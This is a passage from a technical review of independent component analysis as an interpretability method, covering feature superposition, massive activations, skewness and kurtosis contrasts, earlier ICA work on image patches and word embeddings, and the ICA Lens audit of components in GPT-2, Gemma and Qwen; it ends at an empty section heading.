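The amount of dilution depends on how many features a layer holds, which researchers dispute. The 2026 case against superposition rests mostly on evidence from neurons in the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes as few active neurons as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

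inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

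The number of neurons that matter for a token affects ICA more than their share of all neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. By the middle layer, about 143,000 neurons that matter for a token have added their outputs to its vector, or about 27 per dimension. Including inactive neurons, the total is about 124 per dimension. If each of these were an independent source of equal strength, dilution would divide its kurtosis by more than 15,000. Many neurons probably add related information in similar directions, so there may be far fewer distinct features than neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but the stream still mixes the outputs of many neurons.

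Linsefors's argument for compression in the stream applies to networks at or near full capacity. A model that is large for what it has learned would need less compression, so ICA might work better on it.

The dispute also suggests testing ICA on neuron activations. If neurons are already the right units, ICA should return directions close to the individual neurons. It would then add little for those activations, but the agreement would be good evidence that ICA finds the network's own units.

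### When features depend on each other

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose one feature is on for legal text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and another is on for court opinions, which make up 0.1%. Court opinions are always legal text, so the second feature is never on without the first. If the network gives each feature its own direction, the activations in the plane of these two directions take only three values: neither feature on, only the first on, or both on. The table shows three possible components in whitened coordinates.

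| What the component detects | Share of tokens | Angle from the first row | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 0.1% | 0° | 995 |
| Legal text | 1% | 72° | 95 |
| Legal text other than court opinions | 0.9% | 90° | 106 |

The direction for legal text lies exactly at the lowest point between two peaks in kurtosis, so a search that starts there moves away. The legal-text score puts all legal tokens at the same distance from the mean. Turning the direction slightly moves court opinions further out and other legal text closer in, or the reverse. Because kurtosis uses the fourth power of the score, the group that moves out adds more to it than the group that moves in takes away. The calculation gives the same result with log-cosh.

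When a topic contains subtopics with directions of their own, ICA tends to split the topic. For example, with unlimited data, FastICA would return one component for court opinions and another for all other legal text, but none for legal text as a whole. A person could probably interpret both components, but someone looking for a "legal text" feature would have to add them together.

### Does ICA select for independence or sparsity?

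Brain researchers have argued over what ICA finds when its assumptions fail. They commonly use it to split functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow through the brain, into maps that each have their own time course. In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues claimed that two popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, select for sparse maps, which are near zero almost everywhere, instead of independent ones. They supported this with experiments on synthetic data. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that these experiments did not prove the claim and that the algorithms do identify maximally independent sources.

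Sparse axes and independent axes can differ, as they do for the earlier pair of numbers that equals (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) equally often. Each number is zero half the time, so the pair is sparse, but the two numbers depend on each other. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the four points become the corners of a square, and the new coordinates are independent but never zero. After scaling to unit variance, the excess kurtosis is −1 along the sparse axes and −2 along the independent ones. FastICA moves away from the sparse axes and settles on the independent ones, with either the fourth power or log-cosh as its contrast. However, an algorithm that assumes heavy-tailed sources, and therefore always minimizes the average log-cosh, would choose the sparse axes, where the average is 0.39 instead of 0.43.

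The answer therefore depends on both the algorithm and the data. For rare features, searching for sparse components and searching for independent ones often give the same result. In the legal example, the pair "court opinions" and "other legal text" is sparser than the pair "court opinions" and "all legal text", and its mutual information is about 500 times lower. Either search would lead to the same components, so the fMRI dispute matters less for language models than whether the features are independent.

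ICA remained in wide use for fMRI despite the dispute. According to *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* (2026), ICA performs well when its independence assumptions hold, but it is sensitive to noise and can converge to local optima. One remedy for dependence is independent subspace analysis, which looks for small groups of components and allows dependence within each group but not between groups. In the legal example, it could return the plane containing both features, and a person would then have to decide which directions in that plane to interpret.

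### Massive activations

Transformers produce a few massive activations, which are far larger than all the others. They occur at a few token positions, often including the first, and in a few coordinates of the activation vector. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens that later layers attend to strongly, largely regardless of the text's content.

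Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance massive activations account for. In the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of it lay along the first principal component. The share was 97.0% in GPT-2, 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 78% in Gemma-2-2B. This concentration of variance distorted the SAEs they trained. Each training run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features, and in GPT-2 about 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another.

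ICA should handle a single dominant direction better, because whitening gives it the same variance as every other direction. If the massive activations all point the same way and occur on one token in a thousand, they behave like an on/off feature with an excess kurtosis of 995. ICA would use one component for them, probably ranked near the top by kurtosis, and the other components could represent other features.

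Massive activations become a problem for ICA if they don't all point in exactly the same direction. In GPT-2, the variance along the first component is about 25,000 times the average variance in the other 767 dimensions. If one token in a thousand produces that variance, each massive activation is about 5,000 times as long as the typical standard deviation in another direction. A tilt of one degree toward that direction then moves the token about 87 standard deviations along it. If half of the massive activations tilt one way and half the other, the direction gets an excess kurtosis of about 780, although it may have nothing to do with the content of the text. Several such tilts could fill the top of a kurtosis ranking with components that detect attention sinks.

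Log-cosh only limits the damage, but three remedies act on the data before the fit:

- **Dropping the first position.** This cut the share of the first principal component in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur elsewhere. Dropping tokens by length would catch those too.
- **Removing the first principal component.** Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on what was left and added the component back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across runs, up from between 4% and 39.5%. They didn't test this on ICA, and it would leave the tilts in place.
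- **Rescaling every activation to unit length**, as Liu and Han do, which would shrink a one-degree tilt from 87 standard deviations to about half of one.

### Common and gradual features

A kurtosis search misses features that are on for about a fifth of tokens and features that vary smoothly, as formality or sentiment might. Superposition makes it miss more. With four features per dimension, the excess kurtosis of a feature that is on for 10% of tokens drops from 5.1 to 0.3. That is below the 0.59 that pure noise can reach in 768 dimensions, even with a million activations. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens would still have an excess kurtosis of about 6, so the search could find it.

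These features may be very important to the model's computation because they affect so many tokens. If ICA finds no component for a property, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. A better way to check for a particular property is to train a linear classifier on labeled tokens, since this doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

Other features have high kurtosis but no single direction. Hewitt mentions that some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes two dimensions. Suppose the seven days are equally common and equally spaced around the ring, and all other tokens lie at its centre. If one token in a thousand names a day, the excess kurtosis is about 1,500 in every direction within the plane. A kurtosis search would find the plane easily but could not single out any direction within it. Its two components could change from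 run to run, and each would mix several days. Components that vary between runs but always span the same plane would be a sign of such a structure.

### Lopsided features and even contrasts

FastICA's usual contrast functions are even (symmetric), so they can't detect skew, as Ricci and colleagues confirmed. This discards information about rare features, because a feature that is usually off and sometimes on has all its extreme scores on one side of the mean.

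Skewness measures the asymmetry of a variable's distribution. It is the average cube of the variable after the variable is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For an on/off feature that is on for a fraction p of tokens, skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), or about 1/√p when p is small.

| Share of tokens with the feature on | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 21% | 1.4 | about 0 |
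| 10% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 995 |

Skewness detects the features active about 21% of the time that kurtosis misses. Jones and Sibson's index for projection pursuit included both measures, so it could have found these features.

Skewness should also make the search easier. For independent sources with skewnesses γⱼ, the skewness along a direction is Σ γⱼqⱼ³, where qⱼ is again the inner product with source j. We can run FastICA on it by setting g(y) = y², and with unlimited data the update becomes

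w⁺ = Σ γⱼqⱼ²aⱼ

The signal from one feature is now γα² instead of κα³, so it is less faint at a random start, where the overlap α is small. Repeating the signal-to-noise estimate gives a random error of about √(3d/n), and the overlap grows when

n > 3d²/γ²

The corresponding estimate for kurtosis was 15d³/κ². In 100 dimensions, finding a feature that is on for 10% of tokens and supplies all the variance along its direction would take about 4,200 samples using skewness and 570,000 using kurtosis. These estimates are only heuristic, but the skewness estimate grows with a lower power of d, so the difference in sample size increases with the dimension.

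False directions are also less of a problem with skewness. In pure noise, a direction through one activation has a skewness of about d^1.5/n for n activations in d dimensions, which is 0.02 for a million activations in 768 dimensions. Superposition reduces skewness less than kurtosis, by a factor of 8 instead of 16 with four features per dimension. Skewness also determines the sign of a component, because the long tail is on the side where the feature is active.

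Wang and Seigal list existing algorithms that use this information, including STOTD, which uses third-order statistics, and others that combine statistics of several orders. Liu and Han fit with log-cosh, so their results don't show whether using skewness would reveal more features in language models.

Skewness can't replace kurtosis altogether, because it is zero for any symmetric distribution. A network may use the two ends of one direction for two different features, and Cammarata similarly counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. If each end is active on one token in a thousand with equal strength, the skewness is zero, but the excess kurtosis is still about 500.

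## What has ICA found in images and word embeddings?

Real data never fit the ICA model exactly, but researchers began using ICA to find interpretable directions in photographs in the 1990s, and later in word embeddings. These studies came before anyone seriously applied ICA to the layers of language models. Most use fewer dimensions than even a small language model has, and a person can check the results by looking at a picture or a list of words.

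### Edge filters from photographs

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to lines and edges. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) tested whether such responses emerge when an algorithm searches for independent features in natural scenes. They treated small patches of photographs as vectors of pixel values and ran a form of ICA on them. A direction in this space is a small picture, usually called a filter, and a patch that resembles the filter gets a high score.

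Many of the filters picked out edges. Some resembled Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade with distance from a centre, so each responds to an edge at one place, angle and scale. In an earlier version of the work, Bell and Sejnowski compared these filters with those from PCA and ZCA whitening and found that the ICA scores had higher kurtosis on natural scenes.

Later studies repeated the result with FastICA. *Measuring Streetscape Complexity Based on the Statistics of Local Contrast* (2014) used 100,000 patches from 100 scenes, with the log-cosh contrast and no dimension reduction. It found 255 filters and fitted a Gabor function to each. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (2016), maximising kurtosis alone also produces Gabor-like filters. It also notes that Ringach found important differences between ICA components and macaque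 neurons.

Training a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, produces similar filters in its first layer. To compare the two directly, Ricci and colleagues took 100,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels from ImageNet, kept 600 principal components, and ran ICA with the Gaussian-shaped contrast. The ICA filters looked like those in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained on ImageNet. The leading principal components of the same patches looked quite different, with waves spread across the whole patch.

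They also followed AlexNet and two other networks through training. At 50 points in training, they applied each first-layer filter to random ImageNet patches and averaged the excess kurtosis of the filters' outputs. The average was close to zero at first, when the weights were still nearly random, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps before levelling off. In AlexNet, rough edge filters appeared during this rise and sharpened afterwards.

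The timing doesn't prove that training favours high kurtosis itself. Photographs are mostly smooth with occasional sharp edges, so an edge filter's outputs have high kurtosis whatever caused the filter to form. But these filters are the network's own weights, so the network certainly uses them. They are good evidence that directions a network uses can be strongly non-Gaussian, though only for the first layer of image classifiers.

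### Grammar from word counts

The earliest ICA studies of words used counts instead of neural networks. In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) counted how often each word appeared next to each of the most common words in a collection of text. They took the logarithm of each count plus one, reduced the dimension with PCA, and ran FastICA with log-cosh.

Their small experiment covered 100 words from a mailing list about neural networks. They used the 2,000 words that could follow these as the observations, kept ten components, and interpreted them by hand. One component was strong for nouns, and plural nouns also scored highly on another. "Psychology" and "neuroscience" scored highly on both the noun component and one for sciences. Possessive pronouns and modal verbs such as "can" and "must" each had their own component. But the scores for "include" were spread over several components,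 and the modal verbs shared no component with verbs in general.

In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues used 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books, each described by 2,000 counts of its neighbours. They judged the components against 58 grammatical tags that people had assigned to words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. For each pair of tags, such as adjective and verb, they looked for the two components that best separated the words. The score was high if each tag's words lay along a separate axis.

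The baseline was singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to PCA. On average over five runs, ICA separated the tags clearly better than SVD with 20 to 80 components. Both methods kept the same subspace, so the improvement came entirely from ICA's rotation.

### The word intruder test

A word embedding is a vector that a model learns for each word, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional embeddings with word2vec, a simple neural network, on a corpus of mostly news text. They then ran FastICA on them with 512 components.

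Musil and Mareček (2022) asked one annotator to label both ends of every component from its top words. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15, and at neither end of 119. The labelled components included 35 for sports, 28 for numbers and 26 for countries. Some were very specific to the corpus, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David, including Beckham and Letterman.

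Annotators may invent a meaning for a list of words if they know it should have one. Musil and Mareček (2024) therefore used a word intruder test in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. Each question contains four top words from one end of a component and an intruder from the top words of another component. If the four words share a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. The table gives the number of correct answers for the 1,024 ends.

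| Directions | Three people (average) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word2vec dimensions | 317 | 292 | 273 |
| Principal components | not tested | 274 | not tested |
| Independent components | 426 | 467 | 524 |

A person guessing every time would get about 205 right. If people guess whenever they don't recognise the intruder, these scores mean they recognised it at about 276 ends for ICA and 141 for word2vec. For ICA, that is roughly one readable end for every two components, fewer than the annotator's labels suggest. All three people chose the correct intruder for 190 of the ICA ends, compared with 90 for word2vec and about 8 by chance.

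The scores for people and language models aren't directly comparable. The models answered each question five times, with the words in different positions, and passed if they were right at least three times. A model that guessed independently each time would pass about 6% of the time, but one that kept choosing the same random word would pass 20%. Musil and Mareček also tested GPT-4 less extensively than GPT-3.5. The comparison between ICA and word2vec is more reliable, because each model answered both sets of questions under the same rules.

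Most of the readable components were one-sided, with a small group of words far from zero in one direction. They tended to reappear when FastICA started from a different random point, while unlabeled components generally did not. The exceptions included a component for one blogger's posts, whose meaning became clear only after a search of the corpus.

Results were worse for BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so Musil and Mareček averaged each word's vectors over all its occurrences. Most components then grouped words that shared a short string of letters, which reflects how BERT splits words into tokens more than what the words mean.

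### Log-cosh against kurtosis

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared ICA with several other rotations of the same data. They trained 300-dimensional embeddings on 17 million words of English text, whitened them, and ran FastICA with log-cosh. Their version of the intruder test replaces the judge with a ratio: the average distance from the intruder to a component's top five words, divided by the average distance among those five words. A ratio of 1 means the top words are no closer to each other than to the intruder.

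| Rotation of the whitened embeddings | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA with log-cosh | 1.57 |

Rotation leaves the distances between words unchanged, so the scores differ only because each method puts different words at the top of its components.

Varimax, an older method from factor analysis, looks for a rotation in which each word has a few large scores and many small ones. On whitened data, it minimises a constant minus the sum of the fourth powers of all the scores, which maximises the total kurtosis of the components. The comparison therefore suggests that log-cosh finds more readable word directions than kurtosis does, perhaps because a few unusual words dominate the fourth power. But one of the searches may have stopped at a poorer local optimum; ICA's ratio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000.

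ICA also concentrated a word's meaning in fewer components than varimax or PCA did. Yamagiwa and colleagues set all but the ten largest scores for each word to zero and tested the vectors on analogies between countries and their capitals. For common countries, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates 90% of the time with ICA, 44% with varimax and 37% with PCA. With all 300 scores, every method reached 97%. On analogies between adjectives and adverbs, ICA reached only 2% with ten scores, though the full vectors reached only 13%.

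### Are the components the same in every language?

A direction that appears in separately trained embeddings is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for such directions in fastText, a public collection of embeddings trained separately for each language. They ran ICA separately on 50,000 words from each of seven languages and used bilingual dictionaries only afterwards, to match the components. Many components matched well, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. Principal components matched much less well.

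They call the components nearly universal, but their translation test supports a weaker claim. When they used the matched components to translate English words into five other languages, the first choice was correct 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a method that learned the mapping from translation pairs. On embeddings that other researchers had already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43%.

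Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied stricter tests to fastText embeddings in English, Japanese and Chinese. They ran ICA ten times per language, clustered the components, and scored each cluster by how closely its members agreed. Of the 300 clusters per language, only 118 in English, 64 in Japanese and 104 in Chinese scored above 0.8.

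They then took the 118 most reproducible components in each language and looked for statistically significant matches. They found 26 groups with a component from each of the three languages and 21 with components from two. The shared topics included fishing, religion, film, mathematics and war. This is good evidence for a core of shared components, but the core is a small part of each 300-component fit.

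Five people who knew all three languages also judged whether the matched components were similar enough. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, which they interpret as fair agreement between the components and human judgment. But Fleiss' kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, so it doesn't show how many matches they accepted.

ICA also found matching components in different kinds of model. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it to the final features of five image classifiers on 100,000 ImageNet images, and several of the classifiers shared components, such as one for alcoholic drinks. Some of these components also matched fastText components when the researchers used class names to link images to words. Some classifiers matched fastText without having been trained on images paired with text. One did have that training, which might explain its match.

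### A vocabulary is not a sample

In the photograph studies, n is a sample size in the usual sense. The researchers used only some of the patches they could have taken, so a real direction should also look non-Gaussian on new patches.

An embedding matrix has one row for each word in the vocabulary, and these words are not a random sample from a larger population. Yamagiwa and colleagues selected 50,000 words from a list of two million for each language, but they mostly took the most frequent ones. The kurtosis along a direction is therefore an exact property of the chosen vocabulary, so theorems about how closely a sample's kurtosis matches the population's don't directly apply.

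A peak in kurtosis can still come from just a few rows of the matrix. The one-activation argument also applies to words, so a direction through a single word's vector has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n, or more if the vector is unusually long. This peak is a real property of the matrix, but it doesn't show what words have in common. The table gives d²/n for the main studies.

| Data | d | n | d²/n |
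|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph patches (*Measuring Streetscape Complexity*) | 255 | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet patches (Ricci and colleagues) | 600 | 100,000 | 3.6 |
| Gutenberg word counts (Honkela and colleagues) | up to 80 | 10,000 | up to 0.64 |
| fastText, each language (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | 300 | 50,000 | 1.8 |
| BERT tokens (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | 768 | 100,000 | 5.9 |

Most of the fastText components are well above their value of 1.8. Their median excess kurtosis is 30 in English and 12 in Chinese, which has the lowest median of the seven languages. The relevant ratio for kurtosis is d²/n, but Yamagiwa and colleagues use d/n, arguing that false structure is unlikely because it is only 0.006.

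The mean kurtosis in English is 130, more than four times the median, so some components must have very high values. By the on/off formula, a component with a kurtosis of 5,000 in a vocabulary of 50,000 would isolate about ten words, which might share a narrow topic or just have odd vectors.

Restarting FastICA doesn't distinguish a direction that many words share from one that depends on a single word, because every run uses the same words and can return to the same peak. A better check is to fit ICA separately on two random halves of the vocabulary. A shared direction should appear in both halves, while a single-word direction can appear in only one. Matching directions across languages is also a good check, because each language's embeddings come from different text.

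Researchers also have to decide how much each word counts. In an ordinary embedding matrix, a rare word counts as much as "the". For their English embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues instead drew 100,000 words in proportion to their frequency, which gave 14,942 different words, and then added 15,058 others once each. This improved performance on analogies and word similarity. But one very common word can then fill more than 1% of the rows, and a direction that isolates that word would look like a feature that is on for 1% of the data.

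The BERT data are closer to the data ICA would be applied to in a modern language model. They consist of 100,000 tokens in context, so they are a sample from a much larger population. In one component for ships and the sea, "shore" scored highly when it meant the edge of the sea but near zero in "shore up". Li and colleagues also tried ICA on BERT, using translated TED talks, but it did not converge. They attributed this mainly to too little data.

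BERT also has the highest d²/n in the table, so outside evidence is most important for its components. Yamagiwa and colleagues paired 300 of BERT's 768 components with fastText components, matching the most strongly correlated pairs first. The other 468 have no fastText counterpart to support them.

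## Are the directions ICA finds in language models readable?

ICA Lens, released in June 2026, is a set of tools for fitting ICA to every layer of a language model and labelling the components. Liu and Han applied it to GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and their annotators found a meaning for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components. This is the best evidence so far that ICA finds readable directions in language models. It is weaker evidence that the models learned those directions, because the annotators did not label random directions or components from an untrained network for comparison.

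### How ICA Lens fits a layer

For each layer, Liu and Han recorded one million activations from the residual stream, just after the layer added its output. They drew the token positions at random from Pile-10k, a small public sample of a large text collection, and cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. The model processed each document from the start, so every activation depends on the text before it.

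The fit then goes through these steps:

1. Divide each activation by its length, so that all of them have length one.
2. Subtract the mean and whiten.
3. Run parallel FastICA with the log-cosh contrast, starting with as many components as dimensions. After each iteration, measure how far each component has turned, as 1 minus the absolute cosine between its old and new directions.
4. Accept the layer if this number is below 0.0001 for every component, which means a turn of less than about 0.8°.
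5. If the iterations run out first, accept the layer if 95% of the components pass, and flag the others as unstable.
6. If that fails too, halve the number of components and start again, giving up below 16.

The first step keeps massive activations from dominating the whitening. The 95% rule accepts a layer even if a few components keep oscillating long after the rest have settled. In GPT-2 Small, this allows up to 38 unstable components out of 768.

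ICA converged with the full number of components in many layers, but other layers needed fewer. Gemma 2 2B seems to have needed far fewer. It has 2,304 dimensions, but the 47 residual-stream components that Liu and Han later sampled from it are all numbered 890 or lower, which would be extremely unlikely if most layers had kept all 2,304.

### Convergence does not show recovery

Liu and Han tested the first two remedies on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with samples of different sizes. The table gives the number of layers accepted.

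| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Rescaled, strict rule | Raw, with 95% rule | Rescaled, with 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two remedies together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by about a fifth. Earlier attempts to run ICA on language models may have failed because they lacked such adjustments.

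The top row shows why convergence is not evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 rescaled activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. A sample of 1,000 points in 768 dimensions is close to the case where Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário found only isolated spikes. FastICA tends to stay at a spike once it reaches one, so a run can converge quickly on components that would vanish in a new sample. The convergence rule doesn't detect this because it compares each component only with itself one iteration earlier.

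Readable examples can't rule out overlearning by themselves, because a spike could also look readable. Suppose a component points through one activation, recorded at the word "river" in a travel article. The tokens that score highest on it across a large body of text are those with the most similar activations, and many will be the same word in similar passages. An annotator could easily label that list, even though ICA had only picked out one arbitrary token and its neighbours.

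### How non-Gaussian the components are

Kurtosis is a better check. Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of scores along ICA components, public SAE directions, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, scores along the random directions were close to Gaussian, those along the SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and those along the ICA components had the highest.

ICA had an advantage in this comparison because it searched for non-Gaussian directions in text from the same collection, but in GPT-2 Small the advantage is too small to explain the result. If a million activations in 768 dimensions were pure noise, a direction through one of them would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.59. The 50 components that Liu and Han sampled from this model have a median excess kurtosis of about 24, and all but one are at 3 or above.

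The margin between the components and noise is narrower in Gemma. A direction through one noise activation has an excess kurtosis of 5.3 if the search covers all 2,304 dimensions, and 1.3 if it covers half of them. The sampled components have a median excess kurtosis of 17, but six of the 47 from the residual stream fall below 5.3, and three of those fall below 1.3.

The comparison with SAEs is also uneven. Liu and Han scored tokens for ICA along its reading directions, which are meant for scoring, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, along which features contribute to an activation. Scores along decoder directions include more interference from other features, which lowers kurtosis. The result still shows that SAE directions are far from random by this measure, even though SAE training never optimises kurtosis.

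### How much context a component needs

A direction with high kurtosis could track a single word or the topic of a whole document. To tell these apart, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens the model has to read before a component responds. They computed it as follows:

1. Find the token with the component's largest absolute score, and collect the other tokens that score at least half as much with the same sign. This usually gives about 20 examples.
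2. For each example, run the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11.
3. Record the shortest stretch at which the component has the original sign and ranks among the token's 15 strongest. If none works, record 11.
4. Average over the examples.

A component for the word "after" in GPT-2 Small has an ERF of 1.0, so the word alone is enough to activate it. A component for video game language needs 3.2 tokens on average. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives needs 8.6 tokens.

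Most components in early layers need only one or a few tokens. Later layers have more components that need longer context, though every layer has a mixture. Components that need the longest context are often most common in the middle layers.

Components with higher kurtosis tend to have shorter fields, with a Spearman rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains an earlier finding that SAE features with higher kurtosis get better scores from automatic labelling. A component that responds to one word is easy to label from its top examples, while the trigger for a long-context component may lie outside the snippet that the annotator sees. If so, ranking components by kurtosis favours simple features over those that depend on more of the text.

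The correlation has many exceptions. In Gemma's last layer, a component for citation markers has a kurtosis of 94 and an ERF of 7.5. In Qwen, a component with a kurtosis of 184 responds to what looks like a memorised string in a code snippet, and the annotator had low confidence in that label. Text repeated many times in the sample could produce a component like this.

The ERF is a rough measure. Ranking among the top 15 is a stricter test in a layer with 2,048 components than in one with 384. Cutting the text to one token also moves that token to the first position, where transformers often produce massive activations, so a component could drop out of the top 15 for reasons unrelated to context. ICA Lens describes the ERF as a heuristic and lists testing its robustness as future work.

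### The audit of 150 components

To find out how many components a person can interpret, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, including some from the token embeddings. They drew only from components that had converged, so the audit leaves out unstable ones. For each component, an annotator labelled whichever side, positive or negative, had the strongest score.

The annotator used an interactive browser that shows a component's top examples in context, its ERF and its kurtosis. The annotator proposed a label, wrote sentences that should and should not activate the component, ran them through the model, and revised the label until it matched the results. In ambiguous cases, the annotator also looked at tokens with moderate, near-zero and opposite scores.

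| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The share with high confidence is 85%, and sampling error puts the share among all converged components between about 78% and 90%.

Liu and Han also sorted the components by the kind of pattern they respond to. The largest group, with 54 components, responds mainly to particular words, such as "very", "without" or forms of "move". Another 11 respond to surface form, such as words containing the letter Z. Short phrases account for 33 components, and sentence-level patterns, including conditions that start with "if", account for 20. The other 25 include components for Turkish text, immigration policy, the opening of a document, and repeated identifiers that end in a rising number.

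A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of matching and non-matching sentences and scoring each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong, and gave 112 of them at least 8 points.

Many labels became narrower in the process. "Scientific research, Citation" became the full stop after a title in a list of references, and "Polynomial, Quadratic expression" became a minus sign in algebra. Liu and Han say these changes made the labels more precise, and they count both original labels as supported. But someone who used the first label to monitor a model for scientific content would have been detecting full stops in reference lists. The second audit is good evidence that the components respond to something consistent, but weaker evidence that the original labels described it correctly.

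### One label put to the test

The video game component, number 368 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, shows how the sentence tests work. The annotator had labelled it "Gaming language" from its top examples. If the label is correct, the component should respond to gaming advice but not to advice with the same grammar on another subject.

The first test sentence was a warning to players not to fight before the dragon unless a teammate had a certain spell ready. The component scored +21.5, in units of its standard deviation over the fitting sample, and was the strongest of all the components at that token. The control sentence had the same structure but was advice not to leave before dinner unless everyone had arrived. The component's score fell to +0.2 and its rank to 634th. In a second pair, it scored +16.4 on a sentence about a "tank" whose mistakes overwhelm the healers and −0.3 on one about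 a manager who fails to delegate.

This is a demanding control because the paired sentences share their grammar and many of their words, so the component can't simply be responding to "don't", "unless" or a semicolon. But the test doesn't show whether sentences about chess, football or warfare would also activate the component, and two examples are too few to show how often it responds to text unrelated to games.

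Labels based on top examples tend to fit weaker activations less well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that automatic labels did significantly worse on random pieces of text than on a mixture of random and top-scoring pieces, although the SAE features still beat the baselines. Liu and Han did not measure how well their labels predict scores on random text.

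### Reading a word through its components

Liu and Han also used the labels to follow individual words through the layers. In one example paragraph, the word "bank" appears four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice meaning the edge of a river. All four have the same token embedding in GPT-2 Small, since a token embedding depends only on the token. That embedding's strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B".

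In later layers, the strongest components differ between the occurrences of "bank". They include water, place and body movement when Maya is sitting on the grassy bank, and finance and organisations when she stops at the bank before a trip.

The last occurrence is the most informative. The text contrasts a bank that has counters and vaults with "a bank of earth", and the financial components stay active at the second "bank". The phrase means a riverbank, but when GPT-2 processes "bank" it has not yet reached "of earth", and the earlier words suggest money. The labels therefore reflect the context available to the model at that point rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. The example is limited evidence, because Liu and Han explained the pattern after seeing it. Several of the strongest components also have no label, and "Financial" appears among the top components for the grassy bank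 too.

They also ran ICA on the token embeddings of all three models. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also scores highly on a component for women and another for the letter Q. The top components for "king" include one for the letter K but none for men. "Actor" and "actress" differ in the same way. Describing "queen" as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", as is often done, would hide this difference.

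As with word embeddings, the rows here are a vocabulary, not a sample. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and Gemma has 256,000, so a direction through a single average row has an excess kurtosis of about 12 in GPT-2 and 21 in Gemma. A Gemma component for "kick" has a lower kurtosis, 13. The vocabulary probably contains several variants of the word with similar vectors, and a direction through such a cluster is easy to read. Such a direction shows that the model stores similar words close together, which a simple nearest-neighbour search would also show.

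### Who did the labelling, and what they compared it with

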